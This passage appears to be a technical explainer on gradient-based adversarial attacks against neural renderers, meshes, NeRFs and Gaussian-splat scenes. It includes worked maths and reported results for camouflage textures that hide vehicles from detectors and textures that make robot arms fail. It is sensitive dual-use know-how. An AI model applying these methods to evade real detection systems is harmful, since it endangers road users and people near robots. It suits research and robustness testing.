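# Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rendering and 3D Scene Representations

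## What are 3D scene representations, and where can an attack enter?

A 3D scene representation is a set of numbers that a program called a renderer can turn into an image of a place or an object from any chosen camera position. Designers have long used meshes, which are surfaces made of small triangles. Two newer forms have spread since 2020. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network, while 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) stores it as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. Some renderers can also work backwards from a score computed on the image to find the derivative of that score with respect to every number in the scene.

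Engineers mostly wanted those derivatives to reconstruct scenes from photographs. An attacker can use them to compute small changes to the scene, its source photographs or the camera that will make a computer-vision system fail. The survey *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates research on such renderers to 2014 and the first attacks that used them to 2019.

### Storing and drawing a parked car

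A mesh stores an object, such as a red car parked in front of a dark grey wall, as a list of points (vertices) with three coordinates each and a list of triangles that join them. A flat image, called the texture, wraps around the surface and gives it colour. With 10,000 vertices and a texture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the car has 30,000 vertex coordinates and about 3.1 million colour values. Most real-time software draws a mesh by rasterisation, which projects every triangle onto the image, finds which triangles cover each pixel, and gives the pixel the colour of the nearest one.

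A NeRF stores a scene in the weights of a neural network rather than as a list of surfaces. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan et al., 2020) trained a fairly small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour **c** and a density σ, which is roughly how much matter sits at that point. Colour can vary with the viewing direction, so that a car's windscreen can glint, but density depends only on the point, so that the car keeps the same shape from every side. The weights for a whole scene take up about 5 MB.

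To draw a pixel, the renderer sends a ray **r**(t) = **o** + t**d** from the camera centre **o** in direction **d** and adds up what it meets from a near bound t₀ to a far bound t₁:

$$C=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\mathbf c(t)\,\sigma(t)\,T(t)\,dt,\qquad T(t)=e^{-\int_{t_0}^{t}\sigma(s)\,ds}$$

Here σ(t) and **c**(t) are the density and colour that the network gives for the point at distance t along the ray, seen from direction **d**. T(t) is the transmittance, the probability that the ray reaches distance t without hitting anything. So each point contributes its colour, weighted by how much matter is there and by how much of the view to it is still clear. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over samples, where δ is the distance from one sample to the next:

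$$\hat C=\sum_{i} T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf c_i,\qquad \alpha_i=1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i},\qquad T_i=\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Suppose one ray passes through a little haze, then the car door, then the wall. Counting only the red channel, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Sample | σδ | Red | α | T | Weight Tα | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Door | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.703 | 0.562 |
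| Wall | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.950 | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.038 |

The pixel's red value is the sum of the last column, 0.648. Every step is smooth, so the derivatives are easy to compute. Raising the door's red value by 0.01 raises the pixel's by 0.007, and the ratio of these changes is the door's weight. Making the haze denser adds more of its own grey and also hides more of the brighter door. The derivative of the pixel's red value with respect to the haze's σδ is about −0.148. A change in density at one point therefore alters the weight of everything behind it.

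3DGS uses the same blending sum with a different source for α. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, store the scene as explicit 3D Gaussians, stretched blobs that fade out from the centre. Their renderer projects each blob onto the image, sorts the blobs by depth and blends them from front to back:

$$C=\sum_{i} \mathbf c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

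Here α is the Gaussian's stored opacity multiplied by the height of its projected bell curve at that pixel. Three Gaussians with α values of 0.095, 0.777 and 0.950, and the colours in the table, would give the same 0.648. The sorting has no derivative, so a change that swaps the order of two Gaussians can still change the image abruptly. Each Gaussian needs three numbers for position, three for size, four for rotation and one for opacity, plus 48 for colour if its colour varies with direction in the usual way. Kerbl and colleagues ended up with one to five million Gaussians per scene, or roughly 60 to 300 million adjustable numbers.

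### What a differentiable renderer returns

A differentiable renderer produces the image and can then pass derivatives back from the image to the scene. One might expect it to compute how each pixel responds to each scene parameter. For an image of 800 by 800 pixels and a million Gaussians, that table would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020), in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, point out that nobody needs it. What an optimiser needs is the gradient of a single score L, and the chain rule gives that directly:

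$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\Big(\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}$$

where I is the image and θ stands for the scene parameters. The renderer receives ∂L/∂I, one number per pixel value, and returns one number per scene parameter. In reconstruction L measures the mismatch with a photograph. In an attack L might be the error of a car detector, and then ∂L/∂I comes from backpropagation through the detector. The renderer's part of the work is the same in both cases.

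Meshes bring a difficulty that the two blended representations mostly avoid. Suppose the edge of the red bonnet (red value 0.8) meets the wall (0.2) inside a pixel, and the bonnet covers 40% of the pixel but misses its centre. A plain rasteriser tests only the centre, so it gives the pixel 0.2. If the bonnet moves by a twentieth of a pixel, the value is still 0.2. The derivative of that value with respect to the bonnet's position is zero, and stays zero until the edge crosses the centre and the value jumps to 0.8. By the definitions in *GenDR* (2022), a paper on mesh renderers, an ordinary renderer is already differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradients are not useful because a zero gradient gives an optimiser no sign that moving the bonnet further would change the pixel.

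The way out is to treat a pixel as an average over its area. The true average in this example is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and it rises by 0.6 for each pixel width that the edge advances. The scene under the pixel has a sharp break in it, but the integral over the pixel has none. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, set out the general form. The derivative of such an integral splits into an interior term, for colours that change smoothly, and a boundary term:

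$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial \pi}=\int_{\text{interior}}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}\;+\;\int_{\text{edges}}\Delta f\;V$$

where π is any scene parameter, f is the light arriving, Δf is the jump in f across an edge and V is the speed at which the edge moves as π changes. In the bonnet example Δf is 0.6 and the interior term is zero. Standard automatic differentiation recovers the interior term and misses the other.

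An experiment in *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026) shows how much the boundary term can matter. The researchers slid a bar sideways by 0.128 units, which moved its shadow across a patch of focused light, and had an optimiser recover the bar's original position from the image. With the boundary term, the three methods tested returned the bar to within 10⁻⁴ units of its original position in about 40 steps. Without the term, the gradient was zero and the bar did not move.

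Full boundary sampling is slow, and fast mesh renderers approximate. *Soft Rasterizer* blurs every triangle into a probabilistic cloud, which lets gradients reach even hidden triangles, as the 2019 paper explains, but Laine and colleagues object that opaque surfaces then turn transparent near their edges. They also object to the approach of the *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (2017), which keeps the hard-edged image and makes up plausible edge gradients afterwards, so that the gradient does not match the picture. Their own renderer smooths the silhouettes slightly and differentiates the smoothing, and triangle renderers as recent as *DiffSoup* (2026) build on that idea. Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Rasterized Edge Gradients*, leave the image untouched. They pretend that every edge runs exactly between two neighbouring pixels A and B, and arrive at a simple rule for the gradient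 with respect to the edge's position p:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_A}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_B}\Big)(I_A-I_B)$$

plus the smooth interior part.

This makes a mesh's texture easier to attack than its shape, because the texture's colours affect the image smoothly and their gradients need no such repair. Shape gradients are approximations that differ between renderers, so an adversarial shape is probably fitted partly to the approximations of the renderer used to produce it.

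### From photographs to a scene

Artists can model a car by hand, but NeRFs and Gaussian scenes usually come from photographs, by one of two routes.

Per-scene fitting starts from a set of photographs with known camera positions and an untrained scene. The program renders the scene from one of those positions, compares the result with the photograph, moves all the scene parameters a little down the gradient of the error, and repeats. Mildenhall and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 steps per scene, which took one to two days on a single graphics card. Kerbl and colleagues reduced this to 35–45 minutes. Their program also changes the number of Gaussians during fitting. Where the positional gradients are large, it clones small Gaussians and splits big ones, and it deletes those that have become almost transparent. The size of the finished scene, and therefore its memory use, depends on what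 is in the photographs.

Feed-forward reconstruction uses a network trained in advance on many scenes. The network turns a few photographs of a new scene, called source views, into a 3D scene or a new view in a single pass. *NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the NeRF version, called a "generalisable" NeRF, typically works. An image network extracts features from each source view. For every sample along a ray, the program projects the sample's position into each source view, looks up the features there, and feeds them to the NeRF along with the position and direction. The Gaussian version, which *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies, predicts one Gaussian per input pixel, so two photographs of 256 by 256 pixels produce 131,072 Gaussians.

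This difference affects how easily an attacker can compute gradients. In a feed-forward model, a short differentiable path leads from the rendered view back through the network to the pixels of the photographs, so an attacker can treat the whole pipeline as one large classifier. A fitted scene depends on its photographs only through many thousands of optimisation steps, and an exact gradient would have to pass through all of them.

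### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Random noise of the same size typically does far less harm. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the alteration. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. A common choice is 8/255, which allows a pixel value of 100 to become anything from 92 to 108.

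The fast gradient sign method uses the whole budget in one step. If x is the image, y the correct label, f the model and L its loss, then

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attack changes each pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no attack limited to ε per pixel value could raise it more, and the increase would be ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. This is one reason an attacker benefits from having many values to adjust.

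Real losses curve, so a single big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones, each with a fresh gradient:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

The step size η is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. With steps of 2/255, the pixel above might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stay there, or turn back if the sign of its gradient flips. Despite its name, this version increases the loss. Fu and colleagues use a similar method in which Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the size of each step and clipping serves as the projection.

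These updates are untargeted because any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand, such as "bench" for a car, then replaces y with that label and takes gradient steps that decrease the loss. Both kinds of attack extend to 3D scenes when the gradient with respect to pixels is replaced by the gradient with respect to scene parameters, which the differentiable renderer supplies.

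All this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker can compute gradients through the victim model. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. They can then compute the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers, or query the victim many times and estimate a gradient from how the outputs change.

Researchers usually summarise how well a classifier withstands attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still gets right under every perturbation within the budget. They can't try every perturbation, so they report accuracy under a particular attack. If a classifier recognises 90 of 100 car images and PGD breaks 60 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 30%, because a better attack could break more.

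### Measuring damage to an image

A reconstruction has no label to check, so papers measure how much the rendered view differs from a reference image. Three metrics are standard.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

in decibels, and higher is better. Fu and colleagues attacked a generalisable NeRF called IBRNet on eight real scenes, giving it four source views and allowing a change of 8/255 per pixel. The average PSNR of the attacked view fell from 23.73 to 13.30 dB. That is a drop of 10.43 dB, and 10 to the power 1.043 is about 11, so the squared error grew roughly elevenfold. In more tangible terms, the typical error per pixel went from about 17 to about 55 on the 0–255 scale, several times the size of the change to the inputs. (Averaging decibels over scenes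 amounts to taking a geometric mean of the errors, so these are typical values and not exact averages.)

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in two images, window by window. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the resulting features, so a lower score means the images are more similar. In the same experiment, SSIM fell from 0.77 to 0.53 and LPIPS rose from 0.24 to 0.45.

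PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can give conflicting results. When Fu and colleagues gave the network ten source views instead of four, the attacked image had a slightly lower PSNR (12.86 against 13.30 dB) but better SSIM (0.60) and LPIPS (0.39). Whether the extra views made the output worse therefore depends on the metric. The scores also depend on the reference image. There may be no real photograph from a new viewpoint, and Fu and colleagues computed their attack using the network's own output from clean source views instead.

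### Where an attack can enter

Before a vision system gives an answer about a rendered car, someone takes photographs, a program builds a scene from them, someone chooses a camera position and lighting, and a renderer makes the image. An attacker can interfere with the photographs, the finished scene, or the viewpoint and lighting.

Access to the finished scene gives the most direct control. The attacker can repaint the texture on a car's door, push the vertices of its bonnet in or out, or recolour some of its Gaussians until a detector no longer finds a car in the rendering. In a physical attack, the attacker prints the pattern and sticks it on a real door. A limit of 8/255 per pixel makes little sense here, because a real car can have a bright pattern on it. Attackers tend to restrict themselves in other ways, for example by penalising jagged surfaces, keeping to colours that a printer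 can produce, or covering only one panel.

An attacker can alter the photographs without touching the car or the scene file. Fu and colleagues note that source views often come from the internet or third parties, so someone could slip in altered copies. The changes must be hard to notice at a glance, so a pixel budget suits this attack best. The attack might make the car look like fog from a new angle, or make a Gaussian scene too large to fit in memory.

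An attack through viewpoint or lighting leaves the car and the photographs unaltered. The goal is to find a camera position, a pose of the car relative to the camera, or an arrangement of lamps that makes a recogniser fail. Six numbers describe a camera's position and orientation, while a texture takes millions. There is usually no perturbation budget, because a photograph taken from low down behind the rear bumper is as legitimate as any other. The person searching may well be a tester looking for the system's weaknesses.

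Hull and colleagues divide the attackable parts of a scene into geometry, texture, pose, illumination and sensors (including the camera). Geometry and texture belong to the finished scene, and the other three to viewpoint and lighting. They don't list the photographs used to build a scene, perhaps because their survey is mainly about fooling recognisers.

Attacks also differ in what they target. Some target a recogniser, a classifier or detector that takes the rendered image as its input. These attacks succeed if they cause a wrong label or a missed detection, and the image can still look like a normal car. Others target the reconstruction itself and succeed if they produce a bad image or increase computing time. Attacks on the finished scene and on the viewpoint mostly target recognisers, while attacks through the photographs mostly target the reconstruction. An attacker could in principle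 alter photographs so that the fitted car looks fine to a person but a detector still misses it, though the gradient would then have to pass through the detector, the renderer and the whole reconstruction.

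## How does gradient descent make a mesh adversarial?

To make a mesh adversarial, an attacker computes the gradient of a recogniser's loss with respect to the mesh's vertices or texture and uses it to change them in small steps. For meshes, the method goes back to two papers written at about the same time. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao et al., 2018) attacks shape and lighting, while *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2018) attacks shape and texture. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (Su, Gadelha et al., 2018) does something similar with voxel objects.

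### From the loss to the vertices

One step of Liu and colleagues' shape attack is

$$V_{\text{new}}=V-\gamma\,G,\qquad G=\frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\cdot\frac{\partial N}{\partial V}$$

V holds the vertex positions, γ is the step size, G is the gradient and I is the image. N holds the surface normals, which are unit vectors perpendicular to each triangle's face. C is a loss that falls as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label and, in a targeted attack, gains confidence in the chosen wrong one. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the first factor of G. The second factor is how a pixel's brightness changes with a triangle's normal, and the third is how that normal changes with the positions of the triangle's corners.

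The third factor has a short formula. For a triangle with normal **n** and a corner **v**,

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf n}{\partial \mathbf v}=\frac{\mathbf h\,\mathbf n^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf h\rVert^2}$$

where **h** runs from the corner straight to the opposite edge. (The paper describes **h** as running the other way, which would flip the sign.) Sliding the corner within the triangle's own plane has no effect on the normal. Moving it a small distance δ along the normal tilts the triangle by δ/‖**h**‖ radians, so the same movement tilts a triangle of half the height twice as far.

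Liu and colleagues ignore changes in visibility, reasoning that an infinitesimal movement does not alter which triangle a pixel shows. They keep the interior term of the derivative and drop the boundary term, so the chain leaves out the effect of moving outlines, and the attack's steps depend only on shading. This makes the computation fast. An attack usually took fewer than ten steps, or a few seconds, and the renderer handled more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an older renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500.

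They also subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices, so that the attack had more vertices to adjust. In one example, the classifier ResNet-101 labelled a rendered banana as a banana with 99% confidence before the attack and as a slug with 91% confidence after it. In another, they summed the losses from two camera positions, each with a different target label, and produced a single jaguar that the classifier labelled a cat from one side and a dog from the other.

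### One triangle under matte shading

A matte surface scatters light equally in all directions, so its brightness depends only on how squarely it faces the light. With one white lamp of strength 1 and no background light, the pixel value is

$$c=\rho\cos\theta$$

where ρ is the reflectance and θ is the angle between the normal and the direction of the lamp. Suppose a triangle on the car's door has reflectance 0.8 and the lamp is at 45 degrees. The pixel is 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.566. If the triangle tilts 2 degrees away from the lamp, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.682 = 0.546. The change is 0.02, or about 5/255, which is more than half of the usual pixel budget of 8/255.

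Tilting a 2 cm high triangle by 2 degrees requires moving one corner by 0.7 mm. On a four-metre car that spans 400 pixels, 0.7 mm is 0.07 of a pixel. A person would have trouble noticing such a dent, but the tilt changes the brightness of every pixel the triangle covers.

Xiao and colleagues found that vertices in their adversarial meshes moved most at edges and other strongly curved places close to the camera. Their explanation is that moving a vertex there greatly changes the normals and therefore the shading. This seems incomplete, because the tilt formula includes the triangle's height but not curvature, and they had resampled their meshes to make the triangles fairly uniform. Cancellation may explain the rest.

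When a vertex on a flat panel is pushed outward, the triangle on one side of it tilts towards the lamp and the triangle on the other side tilts away. With the lamp at 45 degrees and tilts of 2 degrees, one triangle brightens by 0.019 and the other darkens by 0.020, so their average hardly changes. On a right-angled edge, with the lamp at 10 degrees to the normal of one face and 80 degrees to that of the other, pushing the vertex outward turns both faces away from the lamp. They darken by 0.005 and 0.028, so the average falls by 0.016, and this change remains after a network pools neighbouring pixels.

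### Changing the light instead

The same chain rule works for lighting. Liu and colleagues describe the light arriving from all directions as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, which are fixed patterns of light and dark over a sphere, ordered from broad to fine. They play the part that sine waves play for sound. The pixel value becomes

$$c=\rho\sum_{l=0}^{6}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}A_l\,U_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n)$$

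where Y_lm are the patterns, U_lm are the weights that the attacker adjusts, and A_l is a constant for each level of fineness l. There are 49 weights for each of the three colour channels, 147 in all. The formula is linear in the weights, so the derivative with respect to U_lm is simply ρA_lY_lm(**n**), and gradient descent proceeds as before.

A matte surface gathers light from a full hemisphere, which blurs fine patterns in the lighting, so the constants are small at higher levels. From l = 0 to 6, they are about 3.14, 2.09, 0.79, 0, −0.13, 0 and 0.05. Levels 3 and 5 have no effect, which leaves the attacker 93 useful weights, most of them weak. Liu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the lighting smooth and natural.

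The attack still worked. Under new lighting, the classifier labelled a rendered T-shirt a miniskirt (28%, with T-shirt at 21%), though it had previously recognised the shirt with 86% confidence. Adversarial lighting also existed within a daylight model with three parameters, two for the sun's direction and one for the haziness of the air, but it was harder to find.

Lighting and shape attacks differed most when the camera moved. When the attacks were computed from five views, adversarial lighting fooled the classifier in 64.2% of unseen views, while adversarial shapes fooled it in only 3.6%. This is probably because new lighting changes the shading on every side of the object in a coordinated way, while the dents are fitted to the particular pixels of the views used to compute them. Both attacks carried over better to other classifiers, with success rates between 40% and 81% on four networks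 that had not been used to compute them.

Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial lighting as training data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard dataset, and tested them on 500 real photographs of oranges under projected light patterns. Average accuracy was 4.6% without extra data, 40.4% with 100 added rendered images under random lighting, and 65.8% with 100 under adversarial lighting. Randomly lit images were therefore enough to produce more than half of the total gain. Oranges were the only test object, so it is hard to say how well the further gain from adversarial lighting generalizes.

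### MeshAdv's losses and results

Xiao and colleagues minimise a sum of two terms,

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{smooth}}$$

where the first term measures how far the recogniser is from the answer the attacker wants, the second how rough the change is, and λ sets the balance. For a classifier that gives class k the probability g_k, and a chosen wrong class y′, the first term is the cross-entropy

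$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log g_{y'}-\sum_{k\neq y'}\log(1-g_k)$$

which falls as the wrong class gains probability and the others lose it. (The paper prints it without the minus signs, evidently a slip, as minimising that would push the wrong class down.)

A detector needs a different loss because it makes many predictions per image. YOLOv3, the detector they attacked, divides the image into a grid and predicts several boxes in each cell, each with a position, a score for containing any object, and class probabilities. An object disappears only when no box reports it. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimise the highest score that any box gives to the object's class:

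$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max_{z,\,b}\;H(z,b)$$

H(z,b) is the score for that class in box b of grid cell z. Each step lowers the score of whichever box currently has the highest.

For shape attacks, the smoothness term compares how far neighbouring vertices have moved:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_i\sum_{q\in\mathcal N(i)}\lVert\Delta\mathbf v_i-\Delta\mathbf v_q\rVert^2$$

Δ**v**ᵢ is the displacement of vertex i, and 𝒩(i) is the set of vertices joined to it. If one vertex moves 1 mm while its six neighbours stay still, the penalty is 12 mm², because the sum counts each pair twice. If all seven move 1 mm in the same direction, the pairs among them add nothing to the penalty. The term discourages spikes but doesn't limit how far a vertex can move. Liu and colleagues did set a hard limit, 0.002 units per axis, when they compared adversarial shapes with random ones.

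If the weight λ is too small, the mesh becomes jagged, and if it is too large, the attack fails. Xiao and colleagues chose λ by binary search, in five rounds of 1,000 optimisation steps each. In such a search, the attacker raises λ after a success and lowers it after a failure, ending with roughly the smoothest mesh that still fools the recogniser.

They tested the attack on seven object classes from the PASCAL3D+ dataset, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas, all in one plain colour. For each class they made 72 renderings with different cameras and lights, keeping only images that both victim classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, classified correctly. They then tried to make each classifier label every rendering as each of the other six classes, which took 3,024 shape attacks and 3,024 texture attacks per classifier.

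Nearly all the attacks succeeded, including 98.6% to 100% of those on the hardest target classes. These figures apply to the camera and lighting used to compute each attack. Success was much lower from unseen views and in a second renderer.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people still recognised the objects by showing the adversarial images to 49 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw each image for two seconds, then chose between the true class and the attacker's target. Of 3,820 answers, 99.29% were correct. This is good evidence that the altered bicycles still looked like bicycles. It is weaker evidence that the changes were barely noticeable, as Xiao and colleagues describe them, because someone could see an obvious dent in a bicycle and still choose "bicycle" over "sofa".

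The attacks on detectors were demonstrated on single scenes, and each made the detector miss an object other than the one altered. Altering a rabbit figurine on a desk made YOLOv3 miss the desk, and rendering an altered mesh into a street photograph made it miss a nearby dog or bicycle.

### Shape against texture

MeshAdv does not show whether shape or colour is easier to attack. Success rates were near 100% for both, and the paper measures the two kinds of change in different units. The average colour change was about 3/255, rising to 7–8/255 for the hardest targets. For shape, the paper reports the smoothness penalty, which has no equivalent for colour.

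The shading formula shows that changing texture gives finer control than changing shape. To darken the example pixel by 0.02, an attacker can lower the reflectance by 0.028. They can also darken the red channel alone, whereas tilting a triangle under white light scales red, green and blue by the same factor. However, painted patterns stand out on a plain object, which is why Xiao and colleagues studied shape.

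A recogniser that relied only on outlines would be unaffected by changes in shading, and such recognisers can be quite accurate. Su and colleagues trained networks on rendered shapes from 40 classes and got 93.6% accuracy from black-and-white silhouettes, compared with 95.0% with shading.

But outlines can be attacked too. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) optimises the outline of a flat patch of one fixed colour to hide people from the detectors YOLOv3, RetinaNet and FCOS. The paper argues that such shapes should withstand changes in lighting and camera better than coloured patterns. That seems plausible for a flat patch seen from the front, but less so for a dented surface whose effect depends on where the lamp is.

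### Keeping the mesh valid and plausible

These attacks move vertices without changing the list of triangles, so they cannot tear a hole in the mesh, but they can push one part of the surface through another. Hull and colleagues list this self-intersection as a problem attackers have to control, along with "non-manifold" geometry, such as an edge shared by three triangles. For 3D printing, the surface must also be watertight, and some researchers rebuild it after the attack to ensure that it is.

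Attackers keep the mesh plausible mostly by using penalties. Besides smoothness terms like MeshAdv's, they use the Chamfer distance, which measures how far each point on one surface is from the nearest point on the other. Some restrict the object to a box of fixed size. A penalty discourages bad meshes but doesn't rule them out, so an attacker who needs a valid one still has to check the result.

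Textures have penalties of their own. MeshAdv's sums the squared colour differences between neighbouring pixels of the rendered image. Many later attacks use total variation:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

Because of the square root, total variation penalises one sharp jump of 0.6 along a row of pixels the same as six gradual steps of 0.1. With squared differences, the penalty would be 0.36 for the jump but only 0.06 for the six steps together. Total variation therefore removes speckle but permits crisp blocks of colour, which are easier to print than fine noise.

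Printers also cannot reproduce every colour. The non-printability score multiplies a colour's distances to all the colours in a printable set P:

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}\lvert\hat p-p\rvert$$

The score is zero when the colour is exactly printable. With one channel and printable values 0.2 and 0.8, a value of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and 0.75 scores 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028. Adding the score to the loss pulls each colour towards one the printer can produce.

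### Mesh attacks in 2025 and 2026

Texture has become the usual target. In Hull and colleagues' survey, 15 attacks changed textures and 7 changed geometry. Recent work mostly keeps the 2018 chain of gradients but attacks newer models and requires the adversarial object to work across many images.

Vehicle camouflage is the most established type. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) optimises a car's texture against detectors that include Faster R-CNN and the newer DINO and DDQ. In its tests, two older camouflage methods that also used 3D rendering did worse than random textures on some detectors. Without a random texture as a control, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of any bold pattern for an effect of the gradients. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies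 the same idea to models that describe driving scenes in words, using a loss designed to make the descriptions wrong.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) attacks robot-control models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The simulator these models run in provides no gradients with respect to an object's appearance, so *Tex3D* uses it to draw the background, draws the target object separately in a differentiable renderer with matching camera and lighting, and pastes the object in. The attack leaves the object's shape unchanged and optimises one colour per vertex, blending the colours across each triangle to keep the pattern smooth. The loss is the distance between the robot's actions with and without the altered texture.

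A task lasts hundreds of frames, and the attack gives more weight to those where the image features change quickly, such as during grasping. This raised the failure rate of OpenVLA, one of the models attacked, from 82.1% with equal weights to 88.1%. The table gives average failure rates over four groups of simulated tasks, for attacks that don't aim for a specific wrong action.

| Model | Normal texture | Random noise | Adversarial texture |
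|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

The noise control is convincing here, and plain recolouring in red, green, blue or yellow had similarly little effect on the two OpenVLA models. The highest figure, 96.7%, comes from a targeted attack on OpenVLA in one group of tasks.

Moving the vertices has become less common, but *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) optimises them together with texture. It attacks BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, which combine the images from a car's six cameras into a map seen from above and locate other vehicles on it. The attack starts with a grey cylinder placed 10 cm from a vehicle and optimises it over 28,130 frames of driving data, so that one object works in many scenes. MeshAdv, by contrast, computed a new mesh for every rendering.

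Any object beside a car may hide part of it, so Li and colleagues also tested a plain grey cylinder. For BEVFormer, mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) was 0.370 with nothing added, 0.352 with the grey cylinder and 0.210 with the adversarial one. The optimisation therefore caused most of the drop, but it is less clear how much came from the shape. Texture may account for most of the effect, since a version with fixed geometry and only the texture optimised still worked well in simulation, and they used that version for their physical test.

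Some shape attacks use neither a mesh nor a renderer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) moves the points of a point cloud, a list of positions on an object's surface, so that a language model given the cloud describes the object wrongly. The attack penalises large or abrupt movements, much as MeshAdv did for vertices.

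## How are radiance fields and Gaussian scenes edited to fool a recogniser?

An attacker who has the file of a finished Gaussian scene can compute a gradient for every parameter in it, as with a mesh, and adjust the parameters until a detector misreads the rendering. Each Gaussian can also show different colours from different sides, which a painted mesh cannot do. In a NeRF, no single parameter corresponds to one part of an object, such as a car's door, so the attacker changes the network's weights, or the inputs of a network that generates the object.

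### The 59 numbers of a Gaussian

The standard form from Kerbl and colleagues stores 59 numbers for each Gaussian and is still in use, for example in *3D Smoke Scene Reconstruction Guided by Vision Priors* (2026).

| Stored numbers | Count | Effect of a change on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | Moves the blob across the image, or nearer and farther, which can change the blending order |
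| Size (as logarithms) | 3 | Stretches or shrinks the blob along one of its axes, so that it covers more or fewer pixels |
| Rotation | 4 | Turns the blob, with no effect if the blob is a sphere |
| Opacity | 1 | Strengthens the blob's own colour and hides more of what lies behind it |
| Colour coefficients | 48 | Recolour the blob, by an amount that depends on the viewing direction |

The encoding keeps each Gaussian valid after any step an attacker takes. The file stores the logarithm of each size, so adding 0.1 to the stored value makes that axis 10.5% longer, and no step can make its length negative. The renderer passes the stored opacity through an S-shaped function whose output stays between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the stored value raises an opacity of 0.5 to 0.525 but an opacity of 0.99 only to 0.991, so it is hard for a gradient attack to make a solid surface transparent. Four numbers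 describe the rotation, which has three degrees of freedom, and multiplying all four by the same positive factor leaves the rotation unchanged.

However, the encoding does not connect neighbouring Gaussians the way shared triangles connect the vertices of a mesh, so one Gaussian can drift off the car's door without moving the others.

Colour is the easiest property of a Gaussian to attack. The derivative of a pixel with respect to a colour coefficient is the Gaussian's blending weight times a constant set by the viewing direction. It stays the same as the colour changes, provided the colour remains within the displayable range. By contrast, changing a Gaussian's position, size, rotation or opacity also alters the blending weights of the Gaussians behind it.

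### How one Gaussian can have two colours

The colour coefficients use spherical harmonics, the same patterns over a sphere that Liu and colleagues used for lighting. Here they describe how a Gaussian's colour varies with the direction from which a camera sees it. *TeGA* (2025), a paper on head avatars, gives the formula in matrix form. Written out for one colour channel, it is

$$c(\mathbf v)=\sum_{l=0}^{3}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}h_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf v)$$

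where **v** is the viewing direction, Y_lm are the fixed patterns and h_lm are the stored coefficients. There are 16 coefficients per channel.

Two of the 16 are enough for a car that is red from the side and grey from above. Let z be 0 for a camera level with the Gaussian and 1 for a camera directly overhead. Using only the constant pattern and the one that varies with height,

$$c=0.282\,h_0+0.489\,h_1z$$

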